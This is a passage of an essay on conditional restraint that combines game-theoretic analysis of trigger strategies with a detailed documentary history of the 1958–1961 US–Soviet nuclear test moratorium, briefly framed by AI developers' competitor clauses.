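# Conditional restraint in nuclear testing and climate policy, and what it shows about AI safety commitments

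## What a conditional promise of restraint is and what holds it together

Conditional restraint means holding back from something one could do, on the stated condition that others also hold back. Governments have practised it most visibly in nuclear testing. In 1958 the Soviet Union and the United States each stopped testing nuclear weapons but kept the right to resume if the other did. Climate policy has a related form. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, every country writes its own climate plan, called a nationally determined contribution (NDC), and many include measures the government will carry out only if it receives finance, technology or other support. More recently, developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have published frontier safety frameworks, policies on what they will do when their models reach dangerous capabilities. Some of these frameworks contain a competitor clause, which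 makes a commitment depend on what rival developers do.

Courts do not enforce most promises of this kind, but the economist Thomas Schelling thought they could still hold. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, an essay first published in 1960, Schelling (2005) counted the test moratorium then in force as genuine arms control, although the American and Soviet governments had signed nothing. Each side was giving up some improvement in its weapons, and each would probably resume testing if the other did. He argued that a signed agreement rests mainly on the same expectation. He also admitted that without rights of inspection, the United States could not be sure that the Soviet Union was keeping its side, especially for tests that were easy to disguise.

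### Moratoria and treaties

When a government or company declares a moratorium, it voluntarily suspends an activity without binding itself in law. *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology* (Herzog and Parson, 2016) compares twelve moratoria on matters as different as whaling and human cloning, and treats their provisional character as essential. A ban may follow, or the activity may resume, with or without new limits.

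A treaty takes longer to make and is more binding. Bunn and Holloway (1998), in *Arms Control without Treaties*, describe it as formally negotiated and legally binding, with each side's duties written out. It usually also provides for verification, a way for each party to check whether the others are keeping their promises. Legislatures can delay a treaty for years. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 would ban all nuclear explosions, but it has never come into force. In the meantime, according to *The CTBT and the Origin of the Moratorium* (2021), the world can rely only on "a voluntary restraint policy", which the United States institutionalised in 1993 and every other nuclear-armed state except North Korea gradually accepted.

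Simon Cleobury, an arms control specialist at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argues that a government can use a moratorium to press others to stop, to show good faith before negotiations, or to save part of a treaty that has lapsed (*Can Moratoria Break the Current Arms Control and Disarmament Deadlock?*, 2024). A moratorium also gets stronger over time, because the longer states refrain from testing, the more they come to regard refraining as a norm and the more politically damaging it becomes to break it.

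But a government can revoke a moratorium at any time, and because it acted alone, it has seldom agreed to inspections. Cleobury notes that a nuclear explosion would be obvious, but a state could quietly build up its capacity to test while planning to revoke the moratorium later. Rivals can also ignore a moratorium. France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States have all declared that they no longer produce fissile material for weapons, but this has not persuaded China or Pakistan to negotiate a treaty on the subject.

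Cleobury adds that most states, once politically bound, consider a moratorium to have the same effect as a legal obligation. This claim is hard to reconcile with his point about revocation, and he doesn't count cases to support it. He also uses "moratorium" broadly to cover China's standing pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, which Herzog and Parson's definition would probably exclude.

### Exit conditions and entry conditions

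If two countries' trawlers are overfishing the same bay, one government might announce that its boats will stay in port from Monday until the other country's boats go out. This promise has an exit condition, which is an event that frees a party from restraint it is already practising. The government could instead promise that its boats will return to port on the day the other country's boats do. That promise has an entry condition, which is an event that must happen before a party begins the promised action. In both cases, the event is the trigger.

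These promises fail in different ways. Under the exit condition, half the boats stop fishing on Monday, but a report of a sail on the horizon, true or false, could send them back out. Under the entry condition, nothing changes until the trigger occurs, so two governments that each wait for the other can keep their word for years while the fish in the bay run out.

### When the threat to resume is enough

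Game theorists study this situation with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by cheating whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both cheat. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry recounts, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in early 1950, and Albert Tucker later supplied the story about prisoners. The usual illustrative payoffs are these:

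| | The other side holds back | The other side cheats |
|---|---|---|
| A party that holds back gets | 3 (R, mutual restraint) | 0 (S, the sucker's payoff) |
| A party that cheats gets | 5 (T, the temptation) | 1 (P, mutual defection) |

In a single round, a side that cheats scores 5 instead of 3 if the other side cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other side cheats too. Both sides therefore cheat and score 1 each, when they could have scored 3 each by cooperating.

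Repeated rounds make cheating less attractive, because a party that cheats in one round can lose the other's restraint in the next. How much this matters depends on the discount factor d, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight a party puts on the next round's payoff relative to the present one. A government that expects to lose office soon has a low d, as does any party that thinks the contest is nearly over.

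Now let each side adopt the harshest possible exit condition, which game theorists call a grim trigger: it holds back until the other cheats once, and after that it never holds back again. A party that keeps faith gets R in every round, which is worth R/(1 − d) in total. A party that cheats gets T once and P in every later round, worth T + dP/(1 − d). Keeping faith is at least as good when

R/(1 − d) ≥ T + dP/(1 − d), which rearranges to d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

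With the payoffs above, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. The numerator is what a cheater gains in the round it cheats. The denominator is that gain plus what the cheater loses in each later round. The threshold does not depend on trust, which fits Schelling's view that enemies can share an interest in restraint while thoroughly distrusting each other.

The result shows that restraint can last between two parties who are patient enough, but it does not guarantee that restraint will begin. If each expects the other to cheat, both will cheat, however patient they are.

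### Hidden cheating, secret preparation and false alarms

The calculation so far assumes that each side sees the other's cheating at the end of the round and answers in the next. Suppose instead that a cheat collects T for k rounds before the answer comes. Restraint then holds only if

d^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), that is, d to the power k must be at least 0.5.

For restraint to hold, d must be at least about 0.79 when k is 3, and about 0.93 when k is 10. If two parties each have a d of 0.7, lasting restraint is worth 10 points to each. If the other side responds to cheating after one round, cheating is worth 7.3 points, so neither cheats. If the response takes three rounds, cheating is worth 12.1 points and the arrangement collapses, even though neither party has become less patient or more hostile. Better verification helps by reducing k.

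The delay includes the time needed to respond as well as the time needed to detect a violation. If one side resumes testing in full view, but the other needs three rounds to reopen its test site, the first still collects T three times. This makes breakout attractive, which means ending restraint suddenly after preparing in secret, to gain a lead before rivals can respond. Preparation can also raise the payoff from the first rounds. If it raises T from 5 to 9, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.75 with a one-round delay, and reaches 0.91 with a three-round delay. A party can protect itself by keeping its own sites ready, which shortens the delay, but from outside, readiness to respond looks much the same as readiness for breakout.

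Closer monitoring also brings false alarms, because instruments and analysts make mistakes. If each round carries a 5% chance that one side wrongly concludes the other has cheated, cooperation under a grim trigger lasts 1/0.05, or 20, rounds on average, and will more likely than not have ended by the fourteenth, even if nobody cheats. The parties can reduce this risk by waiting for better evidence, but they then respond more slowly to real cheating. Suppose they spend one round checking every alarm, and the check clears nine in ten false alarms. Cooperation then lasts 200 rounds on average, but a real cheat gains a second round at the higher payoff, which raises the threshold for d from 0.5 to 0.71.

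### Tit-for-tat and Osgood's proposal

A punishment that never ends also suits governments poorly, since they usually want to be able to resume cooperation. The political scientist Robert Axelrod invited experts to submit computer programs that would play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another. He recalls on the *Complexity of Cooperation Web Site* that the simplest entry, tit-for-tat, won. It cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's last move. It won again in a larger tournament with 62 entries.

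A tit-for-tat player punishes a lapse, then returns to restraint once the other side does. This leniency weakens the deterrent somewhat. A party that cheats once and then makes amends gets 5 and then 0 instead of 3 and 3, which is unprofitable only if d is at least two-thirds. Mistakes are also a problem. If one of two tit-for-tat players wrongly believes that the other has cheated, it retaliates, the other copies the retaliation a round later, and they keep taking turns retaliating until another mistake happens to stop them.

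Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, started with rivals already in an arms race. His main observation was that each side was matching the other's hostile moves so promptly that it might match peaceful ones too, according to *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961), a student newspaper's report of his talk at Harvard. In his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, he called the resulting strategy GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction. Under his rules, reprinted in Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), a government should announce each small step in public before taking it, present it as part of a deliberate policy, and invite the other side to respond in some form. It should take larger risks only as the other side responds, but keep taking steps for a considerable time even without an immediate answer.

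That last rule separates Osgood's plan from an exit condition, and critics saw the danger in it. The sociologist Irving Louis Horowitz sympathised with the aim, but objected in *Unilateral Initiatives* that the strategy assumed rational responses from officials whom years of Cold War had made irrational, and that it overlooked the workers whose jobs depended on arms production. Osgood moved some way towards the critics. Bidgood (2021), in *Just GRIT and Bear It*, notes that Osgood's 1980 version of the plan put much more weight on protecting the initiator if the other side defects. She also cites the scholar Wheeler's objection that success on small matters does not guarantee success on larger ones, where the temptation to exploit the other side is greater.

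The historical evidence for GRIT is suggestive at best. Its admirers point to June 1963, when President Kennedy announced a halt to American nuclear tests in the atmosphere and a treaty banning such tests followed within months. Bidgood found a copy of Osgood's book listed in Kennedy's papers, but Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, said he had not heard of GRIT until decades later. Bunn and Holloway also point out that the halt was to last only as long as the Soviet Union refrained from atmospheric tests too. They cite quantitative studies in which GRIT did much better than tit-for-tat at drawing a response, but their own review of American and Soviet practice favours "conditional reciprocity", in which the initiator specifies the response it requires. That term covers both exit and entry conditions, so their review does not show which works better.

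Being believed also conflicts with being able to retaliate. In *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, Bidgood and Revill (2026) advise governments that want a response to choose steps that require sacrifice and are difficult to reverse, because rivals tend to dismiss easy ones as propaganda. But a government that cannot reverse its step cannot threaten to do so, and a conditional promise depends on that threat.

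### Four questions for every case

Schelling expected a halt to all nuclear tests to last longer than a halt to only some. Two rivals can recognise a limit of zero tests without negotiating it, but if each chooses which yields, altitudes and places to permit, they are unlikely to settle on the same limits or to accept different ones as equivalent.

Herzog and Parson observe that a moratorium can end on a date, on an outside event, or by a decision under some agreed procedure. If the trigger is an outside event, the promise needs to describe it carefully. For example, a promise not to test "unless others do" doesn't specify whether a test by a rival's ally counts.

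When there is no inspectorate, the party that decides whether the trigger has occurred is often the one that a positive finding would release from its promise. The mathematics leaves this problem out because it treats the trigger as a matter of observation.

It also matters what each side could do on the day restraint ended. A party with a test site ready and a series of devices built is in a different position from one that would first have to rehire its engineers, even if both made the same promise.

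## How the 1958 nuclear test moratorium began and survived its first breach

The 1958 halt began with separate statements by three governments, each on its own terms. The first came on 31 March, when the Soviet legislature, the Supreme Soviet, resolved to stop all tests of atomic and hydrogen weapons. Over the next few days, Premier Nikita Khrushchev wrote to other leaders to explain the decision. In his *Letter from Nikita Khrushchev to Zhou Enlai* (1958), he told the Chinese premier that he had asked the United States and Britain to join the halt. The Soviet Union had already stopped testing, but the letter included an exit condition. If the Western powers kept testing, his government could "no longer be bound by its undertaking".

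The United States had long since announced a series of tests for that spring. President Dwight Eisenhower replied on 8 April in his *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R* (1958), writing that the Soviet announcement seemed "peculiar". He said the Soviet Union had just finished tests "of unprecedented intensity" and was now declaring a halt "in bold headlines" while adding, "in small type", that it might test again if the Americans carried out their series. Western tests were certain to meet that condition within weeks. Between April and August the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which developed American nuclear weapons, fired 35 shots in the Pacific.

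American officials doubted that Khrushchev had meant the offer seriously. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles later called it "phony" because Moscow could not have expected Washington to cancel its tests, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 382d (Special) Meeting* of the National Security Council. His brother Allen Dulles, the director of Central Intelligence, thought that the Soviet testers had probably been ready to continue when they stopped. But the Soviet government would also have kept its crews ready if it only wanted to be able to answer Western tests. It also had a reason to want a general ban. Khrushchev told Zhou that agreement would become harder once more countries had the bomb. State Department analysts had written in March that Soviet leaders probably saw a ban as a way to hold such countries back while giving up little, according to Burr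 and Montford's (2003) collection of declassified American documents, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*.

Sincere or not, the announcement put Washington in a difficult position. Dulles told Eisenhower in his *Memorandum for the President* (1958) that only concrete actions could counter the widespread picture of the United States as a militaristic nation, and that nuclear testing was the key. In late April, Dulles asked his disarmament advisers whether further refinement of weapons was worth "the moral isolation of the United States". The AEC and the Defense Department opposed a halt. In his April letter, Eisenhower had proposed that technicians from both sides study how a halt could be policed, and Khrushchev agreed. This first step did not commit Eisenhower to either halting tests or continuing them.

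### What the Geneva experts found

The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. Eight countries sent scientists, but Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* describes it as in effect a meeting of two sides, with one Western team facing the Soviet Union and three of its allies. The experts studied four ways of detecting an explosion from a distance: collecting radioactive debris from the air, recording pressure waves, recording shocks in the ground, and picking up the electromagnetic pulse.

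The experts recommended a worldwide network of control posts. The N.Z. Press Association's *Geneva Report* described 160 to 170 stations on land and about ten on ships, spaced 1,000 to more than 3,500 kilometres apart. According to Burr and Montford, the experts concluded that this network could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton (the energy of a thousand tons of TNT) and 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons.

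Underground tests were the hardest to identify. A deep explosion may release no debris into the air, and the shock it sends through the ground is much like that of a small earthquake. A station could therefore record a shock without anyone knowing what had caused it. American monitors already had this problem. *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*, a paper for the National Security Council, estimated that they had a 90 to 100% chance of detecting underground explosions of ten kilotons or more, but no ability to identify them as nuclear. The remedy was to send inspectors to the site of a suspicious shock. The experts left it unclear who would staff the posts and how the controlling organisation would decide that an inspection was necessary.

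The experts also based their estimates for underground tests on very little evidence. Christian Herter, Dulles's deputy and later his successor, recalled in the State Department's *Memorandum of Meeting* that they had judged the system largely from a single underground shot, and that the Soviet agreement had come as something of a surprise.

That agreement mattered more to American policy than the precise figures did. When the Soviet Union announced its halt in March, the United States first responded that the halt gave no assurance against cheating, as the Federation of American Scientists reported in *Cessation of Nuclear Tests* (1958). Now Soviet scientists had endorsed a system meant to provide that assurance. Opponents of a halt inside the American government could no longer say that Moscow refused to discuss controls, though they could still dispute how well the system would work. Edward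 Teller, who directed the weapons laboratory at Livermore, argued that a tester could muffle an underground explosion. The AEC's new chairman, John McCone, warned that talks were "likely to go on indefinitely" while the United States stood still.

The president's scientific advisers had meanwhile removed much of the military objection to a halt. In March a working group under the physicist Hans Bethe had estimated that by the end of 1958 the United States would be ahead of the Soviet Union in nearly all weight classes of nuclear weapon. A halt after the summer's tests would preserve that lead. Eisenhower also had a broader reason. On 20 August he told Lewis Strauss, McCone's predecessor, that the AEC could offer no better prospect than an endless arms race.

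### The offer of 22 August

The day after the experts finished, Eisenhower announced that he was ready to negotiate a suspension of tests, with inspections, with the other nuclear powers. If those powers accepted this in principle, he promised in his *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* (1958), the United States would withhold its own tests "for a period of one year from the beginning of the negotiations" "unless testing is resumed by the Soviet Union". His negotiators would be ready by 31 October.

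Under Eisenhower's offer, the United States would suspend testing only once talks began, and a Soviet test would end its obligation. The treaty under negotiation would allow the suspension to continue beyond the first year, one year at a time, if a new determination each year found that the inspection system was working and that there was satisfactory progress on "major and substantial arms control measures". Eisenhower did not specify who would make that determination or what would happen if the first year ended while talks were still going on.

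The second of these extension conditions would have allowed nuclear testing to resume if an unrelated disarmament negotiation failed. Bethe told Herter in November that he considered this link a sticking point, and the US government dropped it within a few months.

Internal papers show that officials thought carefully about how the offer would look. Two days before the announcement, Secretary of State Dulles described it in *Telegram Secto 8 From John Foster Dulles at USUN* (1958) as "primarily designed to influence world opinion and gain good will", and proposed leaving out some of the difficulties he foresaw. His draft had the one-year suspension beginning on 1 October. The final version tied it to the start of talks, which left all of October free for testing. At a White House meeting that Goodpaster recorded in *Memorandum of Conference with the President*, Herter raised the possibility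 of a nine-month suspension, but worried that the United States would seem to be stopping only until it was ready for its next series.

Britain made a parallel one-year offer on the same day. It had been more reluctant than the United States because it did not want to consider a halt until it had a sufficient nuclear capability of its own. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume III*, Congress amended the Atomic Energy Act in 1958 so that the United States could share more weapons information with its nuclear allies, and Eisenhower secured British participation by agreeing to Prime Minister Harold Macmillan's request for design information. Britain was therefore giving up tests partly in exchange for the results of American ones.

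The Soviet Union accepted the date for talks but not the suspension. On 31 October its ambassador to the United Nations, Arkady Sobolev, circulated a statement in which his government rejected the offer and called a year "just the time needed" to analyse one series of tests and prepare another (*Letter Dated 31 October 1958 from the Permanent Representative*). Herter had worried in August that a nine-month halt would invite this charge, and Eisenhower had made much the same complaint about the Soviet halt in April. Each side suspected the other of stopping when it had the least to lose by stopping, and both suspicions had some basis in the timetables.

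### The rush to test before the halt

The moratorium's start date was announced ten weeks ahead, which gave every party a reason to hurry its tests. Eisenhower had seen a decision coming well before the announcement. On 10 July he told Dulles he was inclined to have the AEC "tack on" to its current series any further tests it really needed, according to Greene's *Memorandum of Conversation Between President Eisenhower and Secretary of State Dulles* (1958).

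The AEC used the time to continue testing. After the 35 shots in the Pacific, it moved to Nevada and set off 37 more between 12 September and 30 October. About half of these were safety experiments, meant to produce little or no nuclear yield. Britain exploded four devices at Christmas Island in the Pacific between 22 August and 23 September. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 30 September. By mid-October Allen Dulles had counted nine Soviet tests, with yields from five kilotons to two megatons or more. The series ended in early November after about twenty tests.

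Time's *Tumult Fallout* reported that Moscow radio declared the Soviet Union had been "forced to resume". Under the terms of its March announcement, the Soviet Union had been free to resume testing since the first American test of the spring, but it waited about five months. Khrushchev's government was therefore the first in this account not to resume as soon as its own terms allowed. The delay may have been restraint, or Soviet scientists may have needed the time to prepare the next series. Time also reported that American experts were certain the Russians had begun planning that series before they finished the previous one.

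When the Soviet government resumed testing, it claimed a new right to test one for one until it had matched the American and British total, unless the West agreed to stop for good. Its statement of 31 October put the number of American explosions since 31 March at about fifty, which is roughly correct if safety experiments are excluded. Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko had described a milder fallback to the Chinese ambassador on 27 October. In the Wilson Center's *Cable from the Chinese Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1958), the embassy reported that Moscow had privately decided to accept a five-year halt if necessary, provided that it could first catch up in the number of tests since March.

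The Soviet rule of matching the West's number of tests differed from tit-for-tat, under which a side that stops testing can expect the other to stop in the next round. Under the Soviet rule, the West could stop on 31 October and still face dozens more Soviet tests. Each extra test the AEC conducted in its final weeks also raised the number of tests Moscow claimed the right to match.

The tests that the United States rushed to finish before the halt also weakened confidence in the system meant to monitor compliance. Signals from several underground explosions in the Nevada series seemed to show that the Geneva experts had been too optimistic. Defense officials concluded that the proposed network could reach its promised level of confidence only at 20 kilotons and above, where the experts had said five. Burr and Montford note that this reassessment was partly wrong, because the Air Force had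 greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, and that secrecy kept the error hidden for several years.

### The Soviet tests of November

Talks opened in Geneva on 31 October, and the United States and Britain stopped testing. Time's *Nuclear Tests Stop* (1958) reported that the State Department and the Foreign Office understood the arrangement would last a year if the Soviet Union set off no explosion that Western monitors could detect and kept negotiating towards a workable inspection system. Because no control posts existed, the trigger for resuming tests was in practice a Soviet test picked up by American and British instruments, and those two governments would judge whether it had happened.

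The Soviet Union carried out at least two more tests, the last on 3 November. This broke no Soviet promise, since the Soviet Union had rejected the one-year suspension and announced that it would go on testing, but it did meet the exit condition in Eisenhower's offer. The offer was to lapse if the Soviet Union "resumed" testing. On one reading, the condition had already been met on 30 September, when Soviet testing resumed a month before the American suspension began. Eisenhower counted only the tests that came after the talks had opened.

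Eisenhower was in no hurry to announce even the two shots. On 5 November his staff briefed him for a press conference. The *Notes on Pre-Press Conference Briefing* (1958) give the "public line" as a denial of having any evidence of the shots, but add that the evidence in fact seemed conclusive. For at least two days the White House believed that the trigger had been met and was prepared to deny it to reporters.

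On 7 November, after the AEC announced that Soviet tests were continuing, Eisenhower issued his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958). He said the Soviet action "relieves the United States from any obligation under its offer", but the United States would continue its suspension "for the time being", and he understood that Britain would do the same. He would have to reconsider if the Soviet Union did not "shortly" renounce testing.

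The declassified papers from around that week do not record the decision, so the reasons for it have to be inferred. The strongest evidence points to public opinion. Dulles had conceived the offer as a way to win good will, and the Soviet Union was now testing in defiance of a United Nations resolution that had urged all three powers to refrain during the talks. Eisenhower cited the resolution in his statement. If the AEC had resumed testing in Nevada, the United States would also have been defying the resolution, one week into a conference it had proposed.

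American officials also cared who would be blamed if the conference failed, and two isolated Soviet tests would have been a poor reason to end it. In December one official argued that the United States would be in "a far better public relations position" if the talks broke down over inspection than over the link to wider disarmament, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*. By January Dulles thought there was not one chance in a hundred that Moscow would accept the controls Washington wanted, but he still preferred to keep negotiating so that the Soviets would be seen to refuse.

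A short wait would also do little harm to the American weapons programme. On 18 November Herter asked Bethe how a long moratorium would affect the American nuclear position. Bethe replied that the United States was better placed than the Soviet Union to keep developing weapons without tests, because it better understood what happened inside a nuclear explosion. He said it already had weapons of "every type in every yield", and that improving the small ones was not critical. Bethe favoured a test ban, and the AEC would have answered differently. McCone was telling reporters that the halt would delay and probably prevent the development of "clean" weapons with low fallout, which he considered essential for missile defence. Eisenhower noted that the Nevada series had stopped before it was finished. But even on McCone's account the damage would build up over years, so waiting a few weeks in November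 would add little to it.

McDonnell's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), which studies three Cold War attempts at nuclear cooperation, including this moratorium, concludes that rivals are more likely to cooperate, and to keep cooperating, when they do not think relative gains are relevant. The moratorium does not fit this finding well, because both sides counted relative gains closely in 1958. American advisers recommended a halt partly because it would preserve the American lead, and the Soviet government objected to a one-year halt for the same reason. The prospect of an advantage helped bring the United States into the moratorium and made it easier to stay in after the first breach.

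### What an unused trigger did

An exit condition permits a party to resume testing but does not oblige it to. If Eisenhower had followed the grim trigger strategy described earlier, American restraint would have ended with the first Soviet test in November. Under tit-for-tat, the AEC would have conducted a few tests in reply and then waited to see what Moscow did. Eisenhower did neither because he judged that the United States was better off not testing that month, whatever the Soviet Union had just done. The standard game excludes this possibility because its payoffs always make answering a cheat better than letting it pass.

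The dates do not support the conclusion that Eisenhower's patience persuaded the Soviet Union to stop, because the last Soviet test came four days before his statement. The Soviet Union had carried out about twenty tests, although it claimed a right to more than fifty. It may have completed the tests that its scientists wanted, or decided that it had more to gain from the talks. American records cannot settle which. They do show that the breach ended without retaliation, and that an immediate American test might have given Moscow a reason to continue towards its full quota.

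The American commitment did change when the United States let the trigger pass without resuming tests. Until 7 November it had promised not to test for a year, and its rivals and allies could hold it to that date. Afterwards it chose to refrain "for the time being" and attached a warning that set no deadline. The Soviet Union had made no new promise either, so from its second week the moratorium depended on each side continuing to judge that it was better off not testing. Neither government tested again until September 1961.

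## How the 1958 moratorium ended in 1961

By August 1959 the Geneva talks had produced no treaty, and the American suspension was due to end on 31 October. The negotiators had adjourned until 12 October so that Eisenhower and Khrushchev could meet first. TIME reported that Eisenhower decided the remaining nineteen days would be too short for any progress. He extended the suspension to 31 December over the objections of the Defense Department and the AEC, and Britain extended its own to the same date. The Soviet government then announced that it would not resume testing until another country did.

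Moscow had refused to promise anything in October 1958, so this was its first commitment since the three-power halt began. The Soviet commitment had an exit condition but no end date, while the American one would expire in only four months. TIME immediately pointed out that the United States would have to either test first and hurt its standing in world opinion, or let the halt continue without the inspections it considered essential.

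### The American pledge runs out

On 11 December 1959 Vice President Richard Nixon called senior officials together to discuss what to do when the pledge expired. According to the State Department's record of the meeting, Christian Herter, by then secretary of state, wanted to say publicly that the United States had no present intention of testing but reserved the right to do so. Privately, the government would continue the halt "on a week-to-week basis".

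Nixon worried that a week-to-week halt might become an indefinite one. Thomas Gates, the secretary of defense, had already seen this happen with some safety experiments. His department had long been ready to carry them out, but there had always been a reason to wait, such as Khrushchev's visit or Eisenhower's travels. He foresaw more reasons, including two summit meetings and an election. Gordon Gray, the president's national security adviser, asked whether the United States would in practice ever resume testing. If not, he said, it would have "an uncontrolled moratorium", meaning one without inspection, and might do better to accept the best inspection system it could negotiate.

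The officials had little evidence that they needed to test soon. Allen Dulles said there was no sign of Soviet underground testing. George Kistiakowsky, the president's science adviser, reported that an expert panel saw no immediate need to test the weapons then in development, though it considered safety questions urgent. The pressure to test came largely from the AEC, the Pentagon and Congress. McCone estimated that 80% of the congressional committee on atomic energy wanted tests to resume right after 1 January. Earlier in the meeting, Nixon had pointed out that Eisenhower would soon return from a goodwill tour as a sort of "prince of peace", and could not order tests within sixty days unless the Soviet Union did something egregious.

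The public announcement was a compromise between the two camps. On 29 December, in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, Eisenhower (1959) declared the United States "free to resume nuclear weapons testing" but promised to announce any resumption in advance. From 1 January 1960, the United States could therefore resume testing after giving notice, even if the Soviet Union had not tested first. The halt continued for another twenty months because the Soviet promise of August still stood and the United States repeatedly decided to wait.

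### Experiments too small to call tests

Eisenhower also said that "laboratory-type experimentation" would continue. The phrase covered what are now called hydronuclear experiments. Weapons engineers wanted to know whether a bomb could produce a nuclear explosion if an accident set off its chemical explosive at a single point. To find out, they fired the explosive around a limited amount of fissile material and measured the very small release of nuclear energy. In October 1959, according to McDonnell, Eisenhower had approved a series of these experiments for January, each with a nuclear yield of less than a pound of TNT.

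His officials disagreed about whether such experiments were tests. At the December meeting Gates asked whether any release of nuclear energy was "tantamount to weapons testing". Herter was content to call them experiments, and said Kistiakowsky was too. McCone expected reporters near the laboratories to call them weapons tests, which would give Soviet propagandists as much material as a real resumption of testing. He therefore opposed doing the work while the announced moratorium was in force. The moratorium expired before January, so his objection no longer applied.

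McDonnell judges that the experiments violated at least the spirit of the halt, but says their purpose remains unclear. They may have been for weapon safety, or for research into how a tester could hide an underground explosion. By January the United States had no standing promise not to test. But if the experiments counted as tests, it had broken its promise to give advance notice and had met the Soviet condition for leaving the halt without Soviet leaders knowing. Soviet monitors had no realistic chance of detecting the experiments, because the yields were about ten million times smaller than the five kilotons at which the Geneva experts had hoped to detect most underground explosions. The *New York Times* reported on the experiments in 1987.

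### Muffled explosions and the number of inspections

Data from the last Nevada tests had already weakened American confidence in the Geneva network. In 1959 Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the Air Force, gave sceptics a stronger argument. If a tester hung a bomb in a large enough underground cavity, the gas would press on the walls too weakly to crush the rock, and a much smaller shock would travel outwards, an effect physicists call decoupling.

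Burr and Montford report that a panel under the physicist Robert Bacher calculated that hiding a ten-kiloton explosion would take a cavity of about a million cubic metres. Bacher doubted that this was practical but conceded that the theory had held up under severe scrutiny. In July 1959 Kistiakowsky told Eisenhower that decoupling, or muffling a blast by setting it off in a large cavity, might weaken the seismic signal by a factor of 200, so that a 100-kiloton test would look like half a kiloton. American analysts believed that about 1,715 shocks of at least that size occurred in the Soviet Union each year. Unless inspectors visited all of them, Kistiakowsky said, they had a negligible chance of catching even one of a series of tests below five kilotons. Eisenhower concluded that it "appeared impossible to control underground tests".

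These calculations used the Air Force's inflated count of small Soviet earthquakes, and they covered what a cheat could do but not whether it would be worth the trouble. By December Kistiakowsky estimated that a big hole would cost 20 to 50 million dollars, and he wondered whether anyone would dig one. Herter suggested that uncertainty could even deter cheating, because a government that did not know what the network could detect might be afraid to risk a test. But the AEC and many senators wanted near-certain detection, and the decoupling theory implied that this was unattainable.

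In February 1960 the United States proposed a treaty banning all tests except underground ones too small to monitor, with the threshold at a seismic magnitude of 4.75, or roughly 20 kilotons. The Soviet government accepted in March on condition that the parties also halt the smaller tests while their scientists worked together on detection. Eisenhower agreed to a shorter halt than Moscow wanted. The leaders planned to settle the length of the halt and the number of inspections at a summit in Paris in May.

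On 1 May 1960 Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane deep inside the country, and the summit collapsed. The incident also made it harder to persuade Moscow to accept inspectors, whom Soviet officials already regarded, with some grounds, as spies. Eisenhower had said in early 1959 that inspection would help to open Soviet society to "qualified observers", and Khrushchev admitted in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. In July 1960 the Soviet delegation offered three inspections a year. The United States was asking for about twenty, enough to visit a fifth of the unidentified shocks above the threshold.

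In the spring of 1961, Kennedy's negotiators offered to go as low as twelve inspections, but the Soviet side had made a new demand that a council of one Eastern, one Western and one neutral member run the control system. Western governments saw this as a Soviet veto over inspections. The Soviet memorandum explaining the demand, quoted in Papers Past's *Meeting On Germany Sought By Russia*, also argued that under the proposed halt to small underground tests, the end of the agreed period "should not automatically free the States concerned" to test. The Soviet Union published the memorandum in June, less than three months before it resumed testing.

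### France outside the bargain

France exploded its first nuclear device in the Algerian desert in February 1960 and had exploded three more by the end of April 1961. It had never promised not to test and took no part in the three-power talks. But it was an American ally, which raised the question of whether French tests released the Soviet Union from its promise.

Whether France's first nuclear test released the Soviet Union from its promise of August 1959 depends on how one reads the promise. In TIME's version, the Soviet Union would wait until "somebody else" tested, so the French test met the condition. In McDonnell's version, the promise held for as long as the United States and Britain refrained, so French tests were irrelevant. The Soviet government did not resume testing until eighteen months after the French test. It evidently did not think that test required an answer, but it had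 not ruled out citing French tests later.

By 1961 Khrushchev was regularly citing the French tests. When the American ambassador told him in May that both countries had an interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, he answered that the French were already testing, according to the State Department's *Telegram 2888 from Moscow, May 24*. He went further on 26 July, telling John McCloy, Kennedy's disarmament adviser, that President Charles de Gaulle was testing "in your interests", according to the Soviet account in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, *Record of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy* (1961).

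McCloy replied that Washington refused to share weapons information with France and that this was damaging relations between the two countries. He suggested that a test ban would be the best way to put pressure on de Gaulle. Khrushchev disagreed. He said that if the United States and the Soviet Union signed, other countries would answer that they had a right to build the same weapons first. He was also unconvinced that Washington was withholding information from France, saying, "I don't have the right to express disbelief, but I can doubt."

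The United States did not control France, so it could not promise that France would refrain from testing. It also could not prove that it gained nothing from French tests. The Soviet promise did not address either problem, so Khrushchev could decide how much the French tests mattered and change his mind when it suited him.

### How both governments prepared to leave

Before his election, Kennedy had privately promised Eisenhower to honour any moratorium that ran into the next presidency. Once in office, he came under pressure to end the moratorium. American intelligence concluded in April 1961 that the Soviet Union had probably not tested in secret, because exposure would have done it too much political damage. But Allen Dulles told the National Security Council that detecting a small Soviet test would be a "matter of luck". Robert Komer, a White House aide, wrote in May that the military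 case for resuming rested more on the growing risk of secret Soviet testing than on anything the United States would learn from its own tests.

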